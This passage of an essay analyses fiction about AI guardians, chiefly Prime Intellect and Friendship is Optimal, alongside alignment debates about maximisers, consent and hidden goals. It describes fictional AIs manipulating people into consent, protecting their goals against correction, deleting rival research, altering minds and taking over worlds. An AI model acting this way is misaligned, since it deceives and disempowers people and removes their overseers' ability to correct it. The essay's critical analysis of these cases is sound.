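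| With unlimited time, everyone will fall into it | 1.4 |
| So the Change will cause far more death than it prevented | 1.12 |
| Lawrence says he agrees | 1.002 |
| Lawrence asks for the stimulation himself | 0.999 |

Her claim about meaning accounts for only 0.8 of the fall. The other 2.8 comes from the argument about pleasure stimulation, which is an estimate of how many people will die. That argument would work just as well on a machine with no view on whether life needs a purpose.

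That argument has a gap, because the risk of falling into the trap may not stay the same. If everyone has the same small chance *p* of falling into it each century, the chance of still being free after *n* centuries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. But if the risk falls fast enough as people grow warier, some of them could stay free for ever. A compulsory trial period might also lower the risk, but Prime Intellect can't impose one against people's orders, and Lawrence can't edit it to allow one. Here too, the disaster depends more on the machine's design than on its generosity.

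The contradiction crashes the system. In the next chapter of Williams's novel, Caroline and Lawrence wake up young and apparently mortal on an Earth with no trace of civilisation. Lawrence is distraught about everyone else, but Caroline is happier than she has been for centuries. She soon plans a walk to Arkansas because it will be hard and might kill them. "It would be something to do", she tells him. Readers who take this as proof that hardship makes life worth living have to weigh her contentment against the apparent loss of the rest of humanity.

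### What Williams thought had gone wrong

In *Technical Background*, a commentary on his novel, Williams insists that he is no Luddite and has no wish to join the couple in the wild. He writes that the story makes a deeply depressing point about humans and technology, which he didn't really agree with in 1994, and that this was one reason he never tried very hard to publish the book. He still considers the point valid, and names Banks as another novelist who struggles with it.

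Williams begins his other commentary, on the Singularity, with Prime Intellect's goals. Singularity theorists had by then done what he called "really ground-breaking work" on goal systems, and by their standards Prime Intellect was badly under-engineered. The Three Laws do not separate short-term goals, which might apply to a single project, from "supergoals", which define a mind's ethics and its reason for existing. Prime Intellect has no underlying ethical system, only rules about what people want right now. He thought that might be enough for a machine built to hold a convincing conversation, but not for one with godlike power.

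Williams also blamed Lawrence, who could have given the machine better ethics and let it run when he might have stopped it. He doubted that real developers would do any better at first. He had come to think that machine consciousness would emerge from fairly simple systems, that people would discover it rather than design it, and that developers would mainly be concerned with getting it to work. He hoped they would learn from weak systems, such as a robot dog, before anyone built a "Seed AI" that could set off a Singularity.

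Even a machine with good ethics could make a fatal mistake, because the universe may not allow it perfect knowledge or control. In Williams's short story *Passages in the Void*, benevolent machines make an error that leads to human extinction. Williams thought a real Singularity would probably level off closer to that story than to *Prime Intellect*, so a machine's ethics should include rules for managing risk.

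### Card counters and un-growth

Williams then turned to what people would do with their time, under the heading "Fun Theory". He thought this was one of the least convincing parts of Singularity theory, and he did not believe that greater intelligence would fulfil people. He argued that fun and happiness are states while life is a process, and that even a Rubik's Cube is enjoyable only because completing it changes us.

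His evidence came from sitting in casinos with card counters, blackjack players who track the cards already dealt so that they know when the odds favour them. For them, he wrote, the first million was an adventure and the second was "just a grind". Some were so good that they no longer had to think about it, and they could barely hide their boredom while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour. They knew from their spreadsheets that their winnings would reliably grow over time despite these swings.

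Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of this. He too thinks solved puzzles are dull, and his remedy is a harder puzzle. Williams himself says that blackjack is simple enough to master completely. The card counters' boredom therefore shows only that people can get bored with a simple game once they have mastered it, and they might have been much happier doing mathematics.

Williams's next argument is harder to answer. If immortals keep growing, whether by solving huge problems or by having children, he reasoned that they will eventually run out of room to grow. They must therefore sometimes "un-grow". Mortals do this by decaying and dying, but immortals might do it by gradually forgetting, or by resetting their lives from time to time, as in the film *Vanilla Sky*. He expected people to hate any version that worked, but thought almost endless pleasure might require some periodic unpleasantness.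 The machines could instead rewire people to be happy without changing, but he doubted such people would still be human, or even alive.

The disagreement between Williams and Yudkowsky depends on whether minds can keep growing forever. Yudkowsky thinks larger minds keep finding new problems, so nobody has to forget the old ones. This only works if minds continue to grow. A mind with *N* bits of memory has at most 2ᴺ possible states, so if the universe limits *N*, an endless life must eventually repeat itself, and Williams is right about eternity.

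It could take an extraordinarily long time to reach, though. A memory of only 300 bits has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of those states would be no fun, but a person needs far more than 300 bits, so un-growth seems to be a problem for the very distant future. Caroline is miserable within six centuries, so her misery must have another cause.

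Williams explains that his characters can no longer grow in any direction that interests them. Lawrence wants to fix the computer, which won't let him. Another character, Fred, can't kill anybody. On the empty Earth, Lawrence and Caroline find that another day of life is worth working for because they can't be sure of getting it. An endless supply of puzzles does not answer this argument about need. A reader of *Complex Novelty* had raised much the same objection.

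In *Technical Background*, Williams supports the argument with a theory of work. A hunter makes a spear, kills a deer and eats it, and when the spear breaks he has a good reason to make another. Williams describes modern technology as a series of "endgame projects", which people build once and regard as finished. Someone who makes hydraulic cylinders on a lathe may never see the crane they go into or know which building it put up. Prime Intellect is the last such project, a machine that builds everything else and never breaks.

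The lathe operator can't see what the work is for, which a rich society could address. But the hunter's satisfaction seems to depend on being hungry, and only that counts against abundance itself.

Williams's own life offers some evidence against the claim that meaning requires need. He had planned to finish a sequel in 2007. In *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, he explains that he spent most of 2006 teaching himself engineering and experimenting with new building methods, which distracted him from the book by giving him "a purpose". He adds that his characters' trouble is that they don't have one. As far as he tells it, he chose this work and wasn't driven to it by hunger or danger. Caroline could have done something similar in Cyberspace, although Prime Intellect could have finished any building for her in an instant.

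Williams also suggested that in an "unwritten Chapter 9", Caroline and Lawrence might wake up back in Cyberspace. The empty Earth would then be Prime Intellect's attempt to keep them happy in the long run, after it learned that people are poor judges of what they need. The planned sequel starts from this assumption. On this reading, nobody need have died for Caroline to be happy, but her hardship becomes a deception. Yudkowsky had worried about that kind of arrangement in 2002, when he imagined staged rescues.

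### Where the novel turns up

A reader can therefore use the novel as a warning about bad goals, or as an argument that abundance empties life of meaning. In a February 2003 Slashdot discussion of Williams's novel, several commenters read it the first way and proposed a "zeroth law", which Asimov had added to his own rules so that robots would protect humanity as a whole. That law might not have helped much, since it would have given the machine another reason to shut down the aliens.

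There is little evidence that alignment writers built on the novel. The most tempting candidate is *Friendly AI Critical Failure Table* (Yudkowsky, 2003), a joke posted that October to SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity. It is a mock table for a role-playing game in which players who botch the design of a friendly AI roll dice to learn their fate. In one outcome, the AI treats every spoken request as a wish and grants it literally. In another, it moves the human species into a virtual world based on a random fantasy novel, TV show or video game. A third reads simply "Everyone wakes up."

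All three resemble something in *Prime Intellect* or in Williams's plans for it, and the novel was already online. But Yudkowsky doesn't name the novel in the table, and people told stories about literal-minded wish-granters long before computers, so the resemblance shows only a shared theme. The entries are one-line jokes and contain no argument that could depend on Williams.

The arguments in the Fun Theory essays described in the previous section don't rely on the novel either. Yudkowsky took the essays' test cases from other writers.

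Outside alignment writing, the software engineer Nedic (2014) used the novel in *Review of Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* to represent one of two schools of thought about immortality. He contrasted Egan's fiction, where whole societies find meaning without death, with Williams's, where people freed from pain and death become obsessed with both. He admired Williams's book but found it "philosophically simplistic". His main example of the hopeful school was Egan's *Permutation City*, the novel whose table-leg carver had horrified Yudkowsky.

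*Singularity Fiction*, a LessWrong thread of reading recommendations, mentions the novel. It also mentions *Friendship is Optimal*, so it dates from 2012 at the earliest. The person who started the thread wanted stories about "bootstrapping and power leveling", the stage when an AI or a person rapidly gains power. Someone recommended *Prime Intellect* and pointed to the second and fourth chapters, which recommends the book for the takeover rather than for Caroline's despair. A reader who then finished the book did respond to the despair, and thought the answer was to keep evolving and pushing against one's limits instead of handing over the work and living at leisure, as most people did after the Change. Williams had already found much the same answer unconvincing.

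## Friendship is Optimal: a story written from alignment theory

Iceman learned the theory of friendly AI before writing his story, whereas Williams took it up after writing his novel. Iceman was a LessWrong user who had read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning and AI. In 2012 he posted a draft of *Friendship is Optimal* for other LessWrong users to edit. That November he began publishing it in instalments on FIMFiction, a My Little Pony fan fiction site, and thanked the LessWrong users for their help. According to TV Tropes, a fan wiki on storytelling devices, he wrote it partly to draw attention to AI research and safety.

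Iceman borrowed at least one scene from alignment theory. A depressed programmer has accidentally built an AI that is about to release a synthetic plague that would fix every human face in a grin, and CelestAI destroys it first. In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), a retrospective blog post, Iceman says that the scene came from the Sequences. The most likely source is *Magical Categories*, in which Yudkowsky attacks a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard wanted machines to learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky predicted that such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces, and Hibbard replied indignantly that a superintelligence would never mistake those for smiling people. In Iceman's version the faces belong to real people, so better recognition of human smiles would not have helped.

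Iceman very probably knew *Prime Intellect* too. His heroine, Hanna, daydreams that CelestAI will discover some law of physics and become omnipotent at once. She then scolds herself for magical thinking, since nobody is likely to hack physics with ordinary computer hardware. The passage does not name Williams's novel, but Prime Intellect gains its powers in almost exactly this way. CelestAI has to get hers by persuading people, which takes up most of the plot.

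### The goal

Hanna runs a games studio and is one of the world's leading experts on AI. Loki, an AI she built for an earlier game, showed signs of wanting to take over the world, so the studio shut it down. She now fears somebody else will build something worse and fail to stop it. When the toy company Hasbro hires her studio to make an online My Little Pony game, she uses the contract to build CelestAI, who appears to players as the pony princess Celestia. Hanna gives CelestAI one goal, which is to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies.

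The AI theory that Iceman was reading often treated a machine like this as a maximiser. It has a utility function *U*, which gives every possible outcome a score, and it chooses the action with the highest expected score:

chosen action = argmax over *a* of E[*U* | *a*]

"Argmax" means picking the action *a* that makes the expression largest. CelestAI is a character who acts according to this formula. She can read an uploaded mind completely, so she can measure how satisfied it is, and she hands out points called bits as rewards. David, one of the first people to upload, compares two of his awards and wonders whether an intellectual breakthrough really made him four times happier than very good sex.

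Most of what she does outside the game follows from the same formula. Nobody told her to seek power or safety, but she seeks both because they help her score higher. A rival AI might stop her from satisfying anyone's values, so she deletes Hanna's published research from every server she can reach and persuades the programmers who might repeat the work to upload.

### How CelestAI gets consent

CelestAI may not upload people without their consent. Uploading destroys the body and cannot be reversed. Her programming also forbids coercion, but only as it defines the term, and consent does not have to be informed or even sober. Lars, who has grown rich from the game and thinks ponies are for girls, gets drunk on one of her virtual beers while she tries to persuade him to upload. She appears to have put much more alcohol directly into his blood.

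CelestAI rarely lies, because people who caught her would stop trusting her. She prefers to choose which truths to tell and when. With David, who is lonely, she keeps bringing up his failures with women and the dating habits of college students. The story leaves unclear whether her account of dating is accurate, but it works on him.

CelestAI's most powerful way of persuading people to emigrate is to change the world around them. Many of the first to go are dying, and for them the choice is easy. Then people in essential but unrewarding jobs start to leave, and life gets worse for everyone who remains. Lars's fortune buys less and less as the people who might have sold him things emigrate.

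This pressure can be strong enough to empty a town. Suppose that one of a hundred residents will leave today, another will leave once one neighbour has gone, another once two have gone, and so on up to the last, who will leave only when the other ninety-nine have. All hundred end up leaving by choice, though ninety-nine of them would have stayed in the town as it was. CelestAI only has to persuade the first. Any kind of AI guardianship raises the question of whether agreement obtained this way is valid.

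The rule does bind her, though. The last man on Earth keeps refusing to be uploaded, so she lets him die. Then she takes the planet apart for materials, which no rule forbids.

She also needs permission to change an uploaded mind, and she gets it by similar means. Lars spends a miserable first month as a pony called Hoppy Times before he asks her to alter him so that he enjoys being one. He complains that she should have arranged for him to decide to ask, then realises that the miserable month was how she did it.

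### Friends made to order

Each upload lives in a "shard", a part of the virtual world Equestria that CelestAI designs for that person and fills with suitable ponies. David's shard has about twenty mares for every stallion. His partner there is Butterscotch, a shy pony he befriended in the game while CelestAI was still controlling her. When he uploads, CelestAI gives Butterscotch a neural network of her own, which makes her a real person. CelestAI keeps most of her past but edits out the constant bullying.

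Iceman has said that CelestAI values the created ponies as much as she values humans. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay on the ways AI could go badly, uses the ponies to address a problem close to Yudkowsky's complaint about the Minds. If a machine surpasses everyone at everything, people may dwell on their inferiority. They may also end up alone, because potential companions would rather spend time with the machine. CelestAI solves this by creating a circle of friends for each person who want that person's company.

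One of Yudkowsky's readers had similarly proposed in 2008 creating new people who would be content with lesser roles. Both schemes have the drawback that some people are made to suit others. Butterscotch is happy with David because CelestAI designed her for him, and an upload can treat such a pony as anything from a wife to a bed warmer. A blog post also titled *Friendship is Optimal*, written for followers of another science-fiction setting, the Eldraeverse, expresses horror that a near-godlike machine should create thinking beings as instruments for satisfying others.

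### What doesn't count as human

CelestAI's definition of a human seems to depend on brain structure. In a distant galaxy she finds a six-limbed species whose brains qualify, and she persuades its members to upload. Other intelligent species do not qualify, and she converts them and their planets into computing hardware. By the end of the story she has consumed the Milky Way and sent copies of herself to other galaxies.

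She does this without any hostility. Suppose *H* is the satisfaction of everyone who counts as human and *X* is the welfare of everyone else. Her utility function is then, in effect:

*U* = *H* + 0 × *X*

Even a tiny gain in *H* outweighs any loss in *X*. If the atoms of an alien city would let CelestAI run Equestria a little faster, using them raises the score.

Prime Intellect also wiped out alien worlds because of how a programmer had defined "human", but its motive was that the aliens might one day become dangerous. CelestAI destroys its victims because they are made of something useful, so a civilisation would be no safer if it could prove it was harmless.

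### A near miss

Iceman's story is about CelestAI, an AI whose makers got nearly everything right. The uploaded people are healthy and effectively immortal, they have company, and they can become cleverer if that would satisfy their values. CelestAI even allows a few people to die when they truly want to. The trouble comes from the gaps between each rule's purpose and its wording.

| Part of the design | What it achieves | What it permits |
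|---|---|---|
| Satisfy human values | A long life fitted to each person | Using everyone else as raw material |
| Through friendship and ponies | A gentle, sociable world | Turning every upload into a pony |
| No uploading without consent | The last holdout stays human | Consent from the drunk, the lonely and the abandoned |
| No changes to a mind without consent | Lars keeps his own tastes for a month | Making that month bad enough that he gives them up |

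The words "and ponies" are in CelestAI's goal only because Hasbro wanted a game. Yet they will probably outlast the stars, because CelestAI judges any change to her goal by her current one. If she stopped caring about ponies, the future would contain fewer of them, which her current goal counts as worse. Lawrence ran into the same obstacle when he tried to correct Prime Intellect.

TV Tropes faults Hanna for this, since she was rich enough by then to build an AI without ponies. But it also notes hints that she mostly knew what would happen and chose it, ponies included, as the best outcome available before someone else's AI won.

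The definition of "human" does much more harm than the pony clause, though the clause is absurd and is what readers remember. CelestAI adjusts people's minds as she uploads them, so they can use their new bodies at once and find other ponies attractive. This probably does most of them little harm. But she dismantles intelligent species that don't fit her definition of "human", and nobody inside Equestria is likely ever to notice.

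In Fun Theory, Yudkowsky set out to show that people could enjoy endless lives without having their capacity for boredom removed. Equestria is an ambiguous test of that idea. Over hundreds of millions of years, hardly anyone there seems bored, but CelestAI can remove a person's capacity for boredom on request, and the story doesn't show how many of its contented ponies have had this done.

Yudkowsky had already written about a near miss of his own in *Failed Utopia #4-2*, a short story he posted in January 2009. A married man wakes in a strange and beautiful place beside a woman designed to be his perfect companion. A superintelligence has moved all the men to Mars and all the women to Venus, and is giving everyone an ideal new partner. Its maker had told it to make people happy and had given it 107 precautions, none of which stops it from breaking up marriages. The superintelligence knows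 that people would not have wanted this, but its programming gives it no reason to care.

Like Yudkowsky, Iceman starts with a kind goal, adds sensible safeguards, and looks for the harm they fail to prevent. The main difference is that CelestAI needs consent and has to persuade people one at a time. The reader sees each of them persuaded and may be half persuaded too. Yudkowsky's machine overrides everybody at once, so his story is over in a few pages.

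In a near-miss story like Yudkowsky's, readers can't always tell the machine's blind spots from the author's. A LessWrong reader objected that the story treats women purely as objects of romance and sex, as if a man sent to Mars would not miss any female colleagues or friends. Another reader replied that this kind of omission is the whole point, since the machine is supposed to be almost right. That defends the machine's behaviour, but the hero doesn't mention female colleagues or friends either, so the omission may be Yudkowsky's own.

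### Horror or heaven

Some readers of *Failed Utopia #4-2* thought it sounded like a very good utopia. Iceman's readers split in the same way, on a larger scale. TV Tropes files the story under "Misaimed Fandom" because some people had to be told that he meant it as cosmic horror, not wish fulfilment. The Eldraeverse post recommends it as a perfect example of getting only the tiniest detail wrong while creating a god. Commenters who thought a copied mind is a different person had a simpler reason for horror, since on their view CelestAI kills everyone she uploads.

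The fan-fiction writer Chatoyance made the most direct case for wanting CelestAI's world in *My Recent Polish MLP Magazine Interview!* (2016). She said that Iceman had tried to write a horror story about "soft genocide" but had perhaps not fully understood his own premise, because the outcome is completely desirable. She called it a special kind of horror, in which people walk joyfully into the monster's jaws. She also thought CelestAI solves the problem of evil, the question of why a good and all-powerful god would let people suffer. In her view, every event inside Equestria adds to the satisfaction of someone's values, so evil in any meaningful form can't exist there.

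Her argument holds for the uploads but fails for the species outside, who meet a nearly all-powerful being with no interest in their good. Believers in older religions could defend almost any god the same way, by counting only the people it favours.

Chatoyance also pointed out that most stories in Iceman's setting end soon after the hero uploads, because what follows has no drama and would read like a travelogue. Readers therefore see much of CelestAI's manipulation but little of the life it leads to. Banks's novels likewise cover the Culture's wars far more than its everyday life.

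On LessWrong, the story became a reference point. When one user was choosing readings to introduce people to AI risk, another suggested the story because it had about the right mix of "almost right". The first user suspected that people who did not like the cartoon would miss most of what made the story's future fun. The second replied that it relied on the same pleasures as *The Sims* or *World of Warcraft*, and that the ponies helped, because they are strange enough to seem like someone else's wish fulfilment. A reader with no desire to be a pony can consider the bargain coolly, but may also blame the ponies for any unease and overlook what happens to the aliens.

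A later LessWrong comment, jokingly addressed to future language models, compared CelestAI with "Clippy", the community's nickname for an AI that turns everything into paperclips. It claimed that CelestAI is the more likely of the two, that "friendship and ponies" misdescribes her real goal, and that people in her care can stay human if they like. Someone replied more seriously that CelestAI would be a relatively good outcome and that they could live with her, but that the most likely outcome might not be as good. Their acceptance reflects how bad they expect the alternatives to be more than any wish to live in Equestria.

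These examples bring the story back into the discussion it came from, but mostly as an illustration. Yudkowsky's essays had already made the point that a nearly right goal can be disastrous. The made-to-order friends are more likely to be something the fiction added, since *Varieties of Doom* takes its answer to human inferiority from the story and cites it by name.

### Iceman changes his mind

On 13 November 2023, eleven years after the story appeared, Iceman published *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*. He was still proud of the story and glad that people enjoyed the setting, but he no longer believed in the theory behind it. Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text, and he saw "nothing like an argmax operation over a utility function" in them. He also thought that AI systems, such as the diffusion models that generate images, pick up human concepts from what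 people have made.

He then attacked the fear that training could produce a machine with secret goals of its own. Developers train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Iceman argued that these corrections reach the whole network, leaving no part of it where a separate agent could develop. As a test, he asked whether anyone would look at gradient descent and come up with this idea if Yudkowsky and his colleagues had never made "alignment" a buzzword.

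Perhaps fewer people would, but an idea can come from an outdated theory and still be right. The argument about gradient descent also has a gap, because training corrects a network only for what it does during training. A network that behaves well because it shares its developers' aims and one that behaves well for some other reason could receive the same corrections, even if those corrections reach every part of both.

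Iceman made a similar case in a LessWrong comment, collected in *All of iceman's Comments + Replies*, that listed what he regarded as failed predictions by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation Yudkowsky co-founded. He wrote that MIRI had expected AI to come from hand-built systems with utility functions, which would rewrite themselves and suddenly surpass human intelligence, an event known as "foom", and that deep learning doesn't look like that. Other users challenged his history. One asked where MIRI had predicted hand-built systems, and another pointed out that MIRI had run a research programme on machine learning and despaired only when it failed.

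One person replied that Iceman had "updated incorrectly". The respondent argued that foom, if it happens, will not happen until AI systems can develop their own software without close help from a skilled programmer, which they could not yet do. This is a good answer on the narrow point, because both those who expect foom and those who don't should expect to see none before that stage, so its absence is not evidence for either side. But the respondent also said that the models still had large gaps in their skills, which is no longer a safe description of the coding agents of 2026. AI systems are therefore much closer to that stage than they were. The reply also does not address Iceman's other claim, that these systems are a different kind of thing from CelestAI.

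Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu later made a complaint similar to Iceman's in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They wanted to answer people who say their work will destroy the world, but found no standard argument or single text to respond to. They published the essay on the website of Mechanize, an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer. Still, a prediction deserves suspicion if no evidence could count against it before the final outcome.

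More recent systems weaken the first half of Iceman's retraction. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that early models such as GPT-2 learned only to predict text. Newer ones are also trained to solve mathematical problems correctly and to give responses that another AI rates highly. This training rewards results, however the system reaches them. An agent trained this way to keep working at a long task is closer to CelestAI than a pure text predictor is, though it need not contain anything like an explicit utility function.

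The same page argues that even pure prediction wouldn't make a machine human, since an actress could learn to predict every drunk in a bar without getting drunk. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares AI training with a theory that the human brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensations. People may be predictors in that sense and still make plans. If so, the fact that a language model learned by predicting words doesn't let Iceman conclude that it has no goals, or his opponents conclude that it has alien ones.

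The second half of the retraction, on human concepts, has held up better. *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist* describes expecting to find alien emotions in language models, or human emotions missing, and noticing almost no sign of either. These are one person's impressions, and a system trained on human writing would sound familiar whatever was going on inside it. But they still count against the smile plague, in which the machine does not understand what a smile is for.

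They are much weaker against CelestAI, who understands human values better than any human does and even claims her conduct is ethical by human standards, but pursues a slightly wrong goal to its extreme. A machine that had learned every human concept could do the same if its training made it push hard for whatever its developers happened to reward.

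## What makes AI guardianship acceptable

Iceman's readers split fairly evenly over whether CelestAI's world is a utopia or a particularly horrifying dystopia, according to *MLP*, an essay about My Little Pony on the writer Gwern Branwen's website. A typical reader thought living there would be hell, but better than our world today.

That reader is judging how people would fare. In AI guardianship, an AI holds decisive power over humans and uses it, or claims to use it, for their good. This also raises a question about authority, because a ruler can look after people very well even if they never agreed to be ruled and can't remove the ruler.

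### Guarded from harm

Jack Williamson set out this problem in his 1947 novelette "With Folded Hands". Mechanical servants called humanoids arrive in a town under a Prime Directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take over the work, then forbid anything that might hurt someone, including most of what people enjoy. They operate on the brains of people who stay unhappy, including their own inventor, who has been trying to undo what he made. After the operation, he is cheerful and admires them.

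Alignment writers later adopted the story as an early warning. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) listed it in a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who posted on LessWrong as lukeprog and at the time ran the organisation now called MIRI, read the story as a case of "perverse instantiation", Bostrom's term for an AI that fulfils its goal in a way its makers never wanted. But he did not claim to have learned this from Williamson. When another user questioned the value of such a history, he replied that there had been a remote chance of finding a good idea he hadn't met elsewhere, but he had found none.

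The inventor's operation matters most for guardianship. Afterward, he is sincerely happy and would say he approves of the humanoids, but his approval is worthless as evidence because the humanoids produced it.

### Five questions

The stories suggest five questions about a guardian. Did people consent to it? Can they leave? Can they correct or remove it? Does it shape the wishes it then satisfies? Do human decisions still have consequences? Williamson's humanoids do badly on all five. The other three guardians have mixed records.

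The table's entries for the Minds come mostly from Banks's essay and from *The Player of Games*, in which Gurgeh, a champion game player, competes in the brutal empire of Azad.

| Question | The Minds | Prime Intellect | CelestAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people consent? | Rarely in so many words. Most are born into the Culture, though ships and habitats voted separately on the Idiran War | No. It revives Caroline and later moves everyone into Cyberspace without asking | Formally. Everyone who uploads has said yes, but consent need not be informed or sober |
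| Can they leave? | Yes, at a price. They lose the Culture's technology, and Contact supervises their arrival elsewhere | No. It revives even people who kill themselves | No. Uploading destroys the body, though she lets a few people die |
| Can they correct or remove it? | Partly. Anyone can call a referendum, but a machine usually carries out the result | Not by design. Lawrence can read its concepts but can't edit them | No. She protects her goal and deletes research that could produce a rival |
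| Does it shape their wishes? | Yes. Minds designed the Culture's language to influence how its speakers think | Very little. It may not alter a mind without permission | Yes. She lets Lars be miserable until he asks her to change him |
| Do human decisions have consequences? | Some do. Gurgeh helps to bring down an empire, though the Minds picked him for the job | Hardly any, until Caroline and Lawrence end the Change | Few. She respects a refusal to upload, but works to make refusing pointless |

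Prime Intellect has the worst record on consent but the best on leaving people's wishes alone. CelestAI is nearly the reverse, since she waits for people to consent but is very good at getting them to do so. A guardian that can shape people's wishes can therefore pass the other tests easily, for example by letting people leave after making sure that nobody wants to.

The Minds' influence is gentler than CelestAI's, but it reaches everyone. The New Atlantis describes how Gurgeh's personality shifts when he spends months speaking the language of Azad instead of the Culture's Marain. Later, after speaking Marain again, he starts to arrange his pieces on the board the way the Culture arranges its society. Every upbringing shapes people in a similar way, so this influence alone can't disqualify a guardian. But children usually outgrow their parents' authority, and few parents could predict which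 upbringing would keep their children obedient for life, while the Minds might be able to.

Leaving the Culture is also easier for some than for others. A person who leaves loses access to its technology. The Peace faction, which broke away just before the Idiran War when the majority voted to fight, seems to have kept its technology. In Banks's essay, it still has millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals after the war. People who disagree with the majority can evidently leave in comfort if enough Minds disagree too. A murderer has less choice. Sci Phi Journal's *Why the Culture Wins* (2017) points out that serious offenders get slap-drones whether they want them or not, although Banks wrote that nothing in the Culture is compulsory.

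In 1970, the British mathematician I. J. Good explained why an off switch might not be enough to remove a guardian. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, Good imagines a machine that recommends its own operators, suggests paying them well, and picks older men who aren't worried about losing their jobs. Humans control the switch until the last stage, when the machine replaces the operators with robots.

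### The last one to say yes

Suppose a woman called Ruth doesn't want to upload, and a guardian like CelestAI wants her to agree but may not force her or lie to her. It leaves Ruth alone and talks to her close friend, who is seriously ill and accepts at once. Ruth's sister misses the friend and follows. Ruth's daughter uploads to study things that no human university can teach any more. Finally Ruth's husband goes to be with their daughter, and when the guardian asks Ruth again, she agrees.

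To illustrate Ruth's answer with invented numbers, suppose life on Earth is worth 10 to her, plus 3 for each of the four people still there. Uploading is worth 2, plus 3 for each of them who has already uploaded.

| People who have uploaded | Value of staying | Value of uploading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 2 |
| 3 | 13 | 11 |
| 4 | 10 | 14 |

Ruth refuses to upload until the fourth person leaves. She is then right to accept, because uploading is worth 14 to her and staying is now worth only 10. But staying was worth 22 at the start. Her acceptance shows that uploading is better than being left behind, a situation the guardian brought about, but not that it is better than the life she had.

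The guardian could have asked all five at once whether they wanted to go together. Ruth would then have been choosing between 22 and 14, and she would have said no. She consented only because of the order in which the guardian made its offers, even if everything it said was true.

A defender of the guardian could fairly say that the others had every right to go, and that Ruth has no veto over her husband's life. When the young leave a village for the city, we don't usually say that someone has coerced the last resident. But the guardian is more like a property developer who buys every house around the one owner who won't sell. Each neighbour sells willingly, but the developer chooses the order of the sales to make the last owner's refusal unbearable. The guardian got its way by changing Ruth's circumstances rather than her values, so a rule against tampering with minds would not have protected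 her.

Allowing only honest argument wouldn't help much either. Giving Ruth reasons she can assess is different from exploiting a quirk of her brain to get the same answer. But CelestAI selects which truths to tell, and that could still lead Ruth, by a series of reasonable steps, somewhere she would once have refused to go.

CelestAI has an even simpler method. TV Tropes notes that she will keep asking however often a person refuses, and that a yes counts even if the person says it in anger or frustration. A no lasts until the next request and a yes lasts for ever. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that Ruth snaps and says yes on any given day. Over ten years of daily requests, the chance that she says it at least once is

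1 − 0.999³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 0.97

Requiring her to say yes on two consecutive days would cut this to less than half a percent, if her moods on different days are unrelated. That would protect her from saying yes because of a bad afternoon, but not from saying yes because she has lost her family, since by then she would mean it every day.

A person who refuses to upload can still become part of the guardian's plans. In *Always Say No*, Defoloce's sequel to another writer's *Friendship is Optimal*, most people are gone and civilisation has almost collapsed. CelestAI enlists Gregory, a former soldier still living outside Equestria, to help her reach others who are now willing to upload.

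The guardian could make Ruth's consent more meaningful by telling her what it had arranged, making joint offers to families, and accepting her consent only if it lasts. Letting her reverse the decision would help most, because she can't know what she is agreeing to. A LessWrong commenter discussing uploads in the Culture pointed out that an uploaded mind is at the mercy of whoever holds the data, perhaps a thousand years later. Even well-informed consent today can't cover what that person might do.

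### Who would accept a guardian

Banks comes closest to the view that guardianship is acceptable if the guardian is good and people can leave. He said he would gladly live in the Culture, and in his essay people are free to leave it. A commenter on *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025), a hostile reading of Banks, would also "absolutely" live there, on the one condition that they felt confident they could resist conditioning and peer pressure. But people whom the Minds had successfully conditioned would presumably feel just as confident.

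Others think humans need a guardian whether or not they like the idea. One of Yudkowsky's readers argued in reply to *Amputation of Destiny* that only something like the Minds could protect people from would-be tyrants. Williams, whose own fictional guardian ends badly, wrote that "we need these machines" because humanity has reached the limit of what its value systems can sanely handle. He had in mind people's inability to stop breeding or paving over forests on an already crowded planet.

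A commenter in the 2025 discussion argued for handing control to AIs because they would be more competent. The commenter conceded that the Culture considerably disempowers humanity, but thought that humans making the final decisions could not have won the Idiran War. In the commenter's analogy, someone whose life depended on beating Garry Kasparov at chess would do better to let the chess program Stockfish choose the moves.

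The comparison works for a war that one has already decided to fight. Chess players agree on what counts as winning, and Stockfish has no say in whether to play. A government spends much of its time deciding what to aim for and whether to act, and the Culture's own ships and habitats disagreed about whether to go to war. People could choose the goals and let the machine decide how to reach them, but the two are hard to separate when only the machine understands the situation. A writer named Cade saw the same difficulty for states in a 1966 text excerpted in lukeprog's timeline. He argued that a government gets worse advice if it restricts what its machine may know, but virtually surrenders the country to the machine's judgement if it restricts nothing. Cade expected rivalry between nations to push them towards surrender.

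The opposite view is that any permanent superior, however kind, takes away people's control over their own lives. Yudkowsky's complaint about the extra lion is one version. *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* gives a more political one, arguing that the Minds treat humans more like pets than independent agents, lavishing treats on them while denying them any real influence. The essay compares the Culture's luxuries to modern comforts, which would have looked like utopia to our ancestors but now leave us wanting other things, such as justice and self-determination. Better treatment doesn't answer this objection, and a better guardian may even make the problem worse, since people will have less reason to learn to manage without one.

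*Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, describes a dozen possible outcomes of superintelligence, including AI guardians that differ in how much they do and how openly they do it. The "benevolent dictator" runs the world openly. It divides the Earth into sectors for different ways of life, lets people move between them, and enforces a few universal rules under close surveillance. The "protector god" looks after people so discreetly that many doubt it exists, and it allows some preventable suffering so that it can stay hidden. The "gatekeeper" interferes only as much as it must to stop anyone from building another superintelligence.

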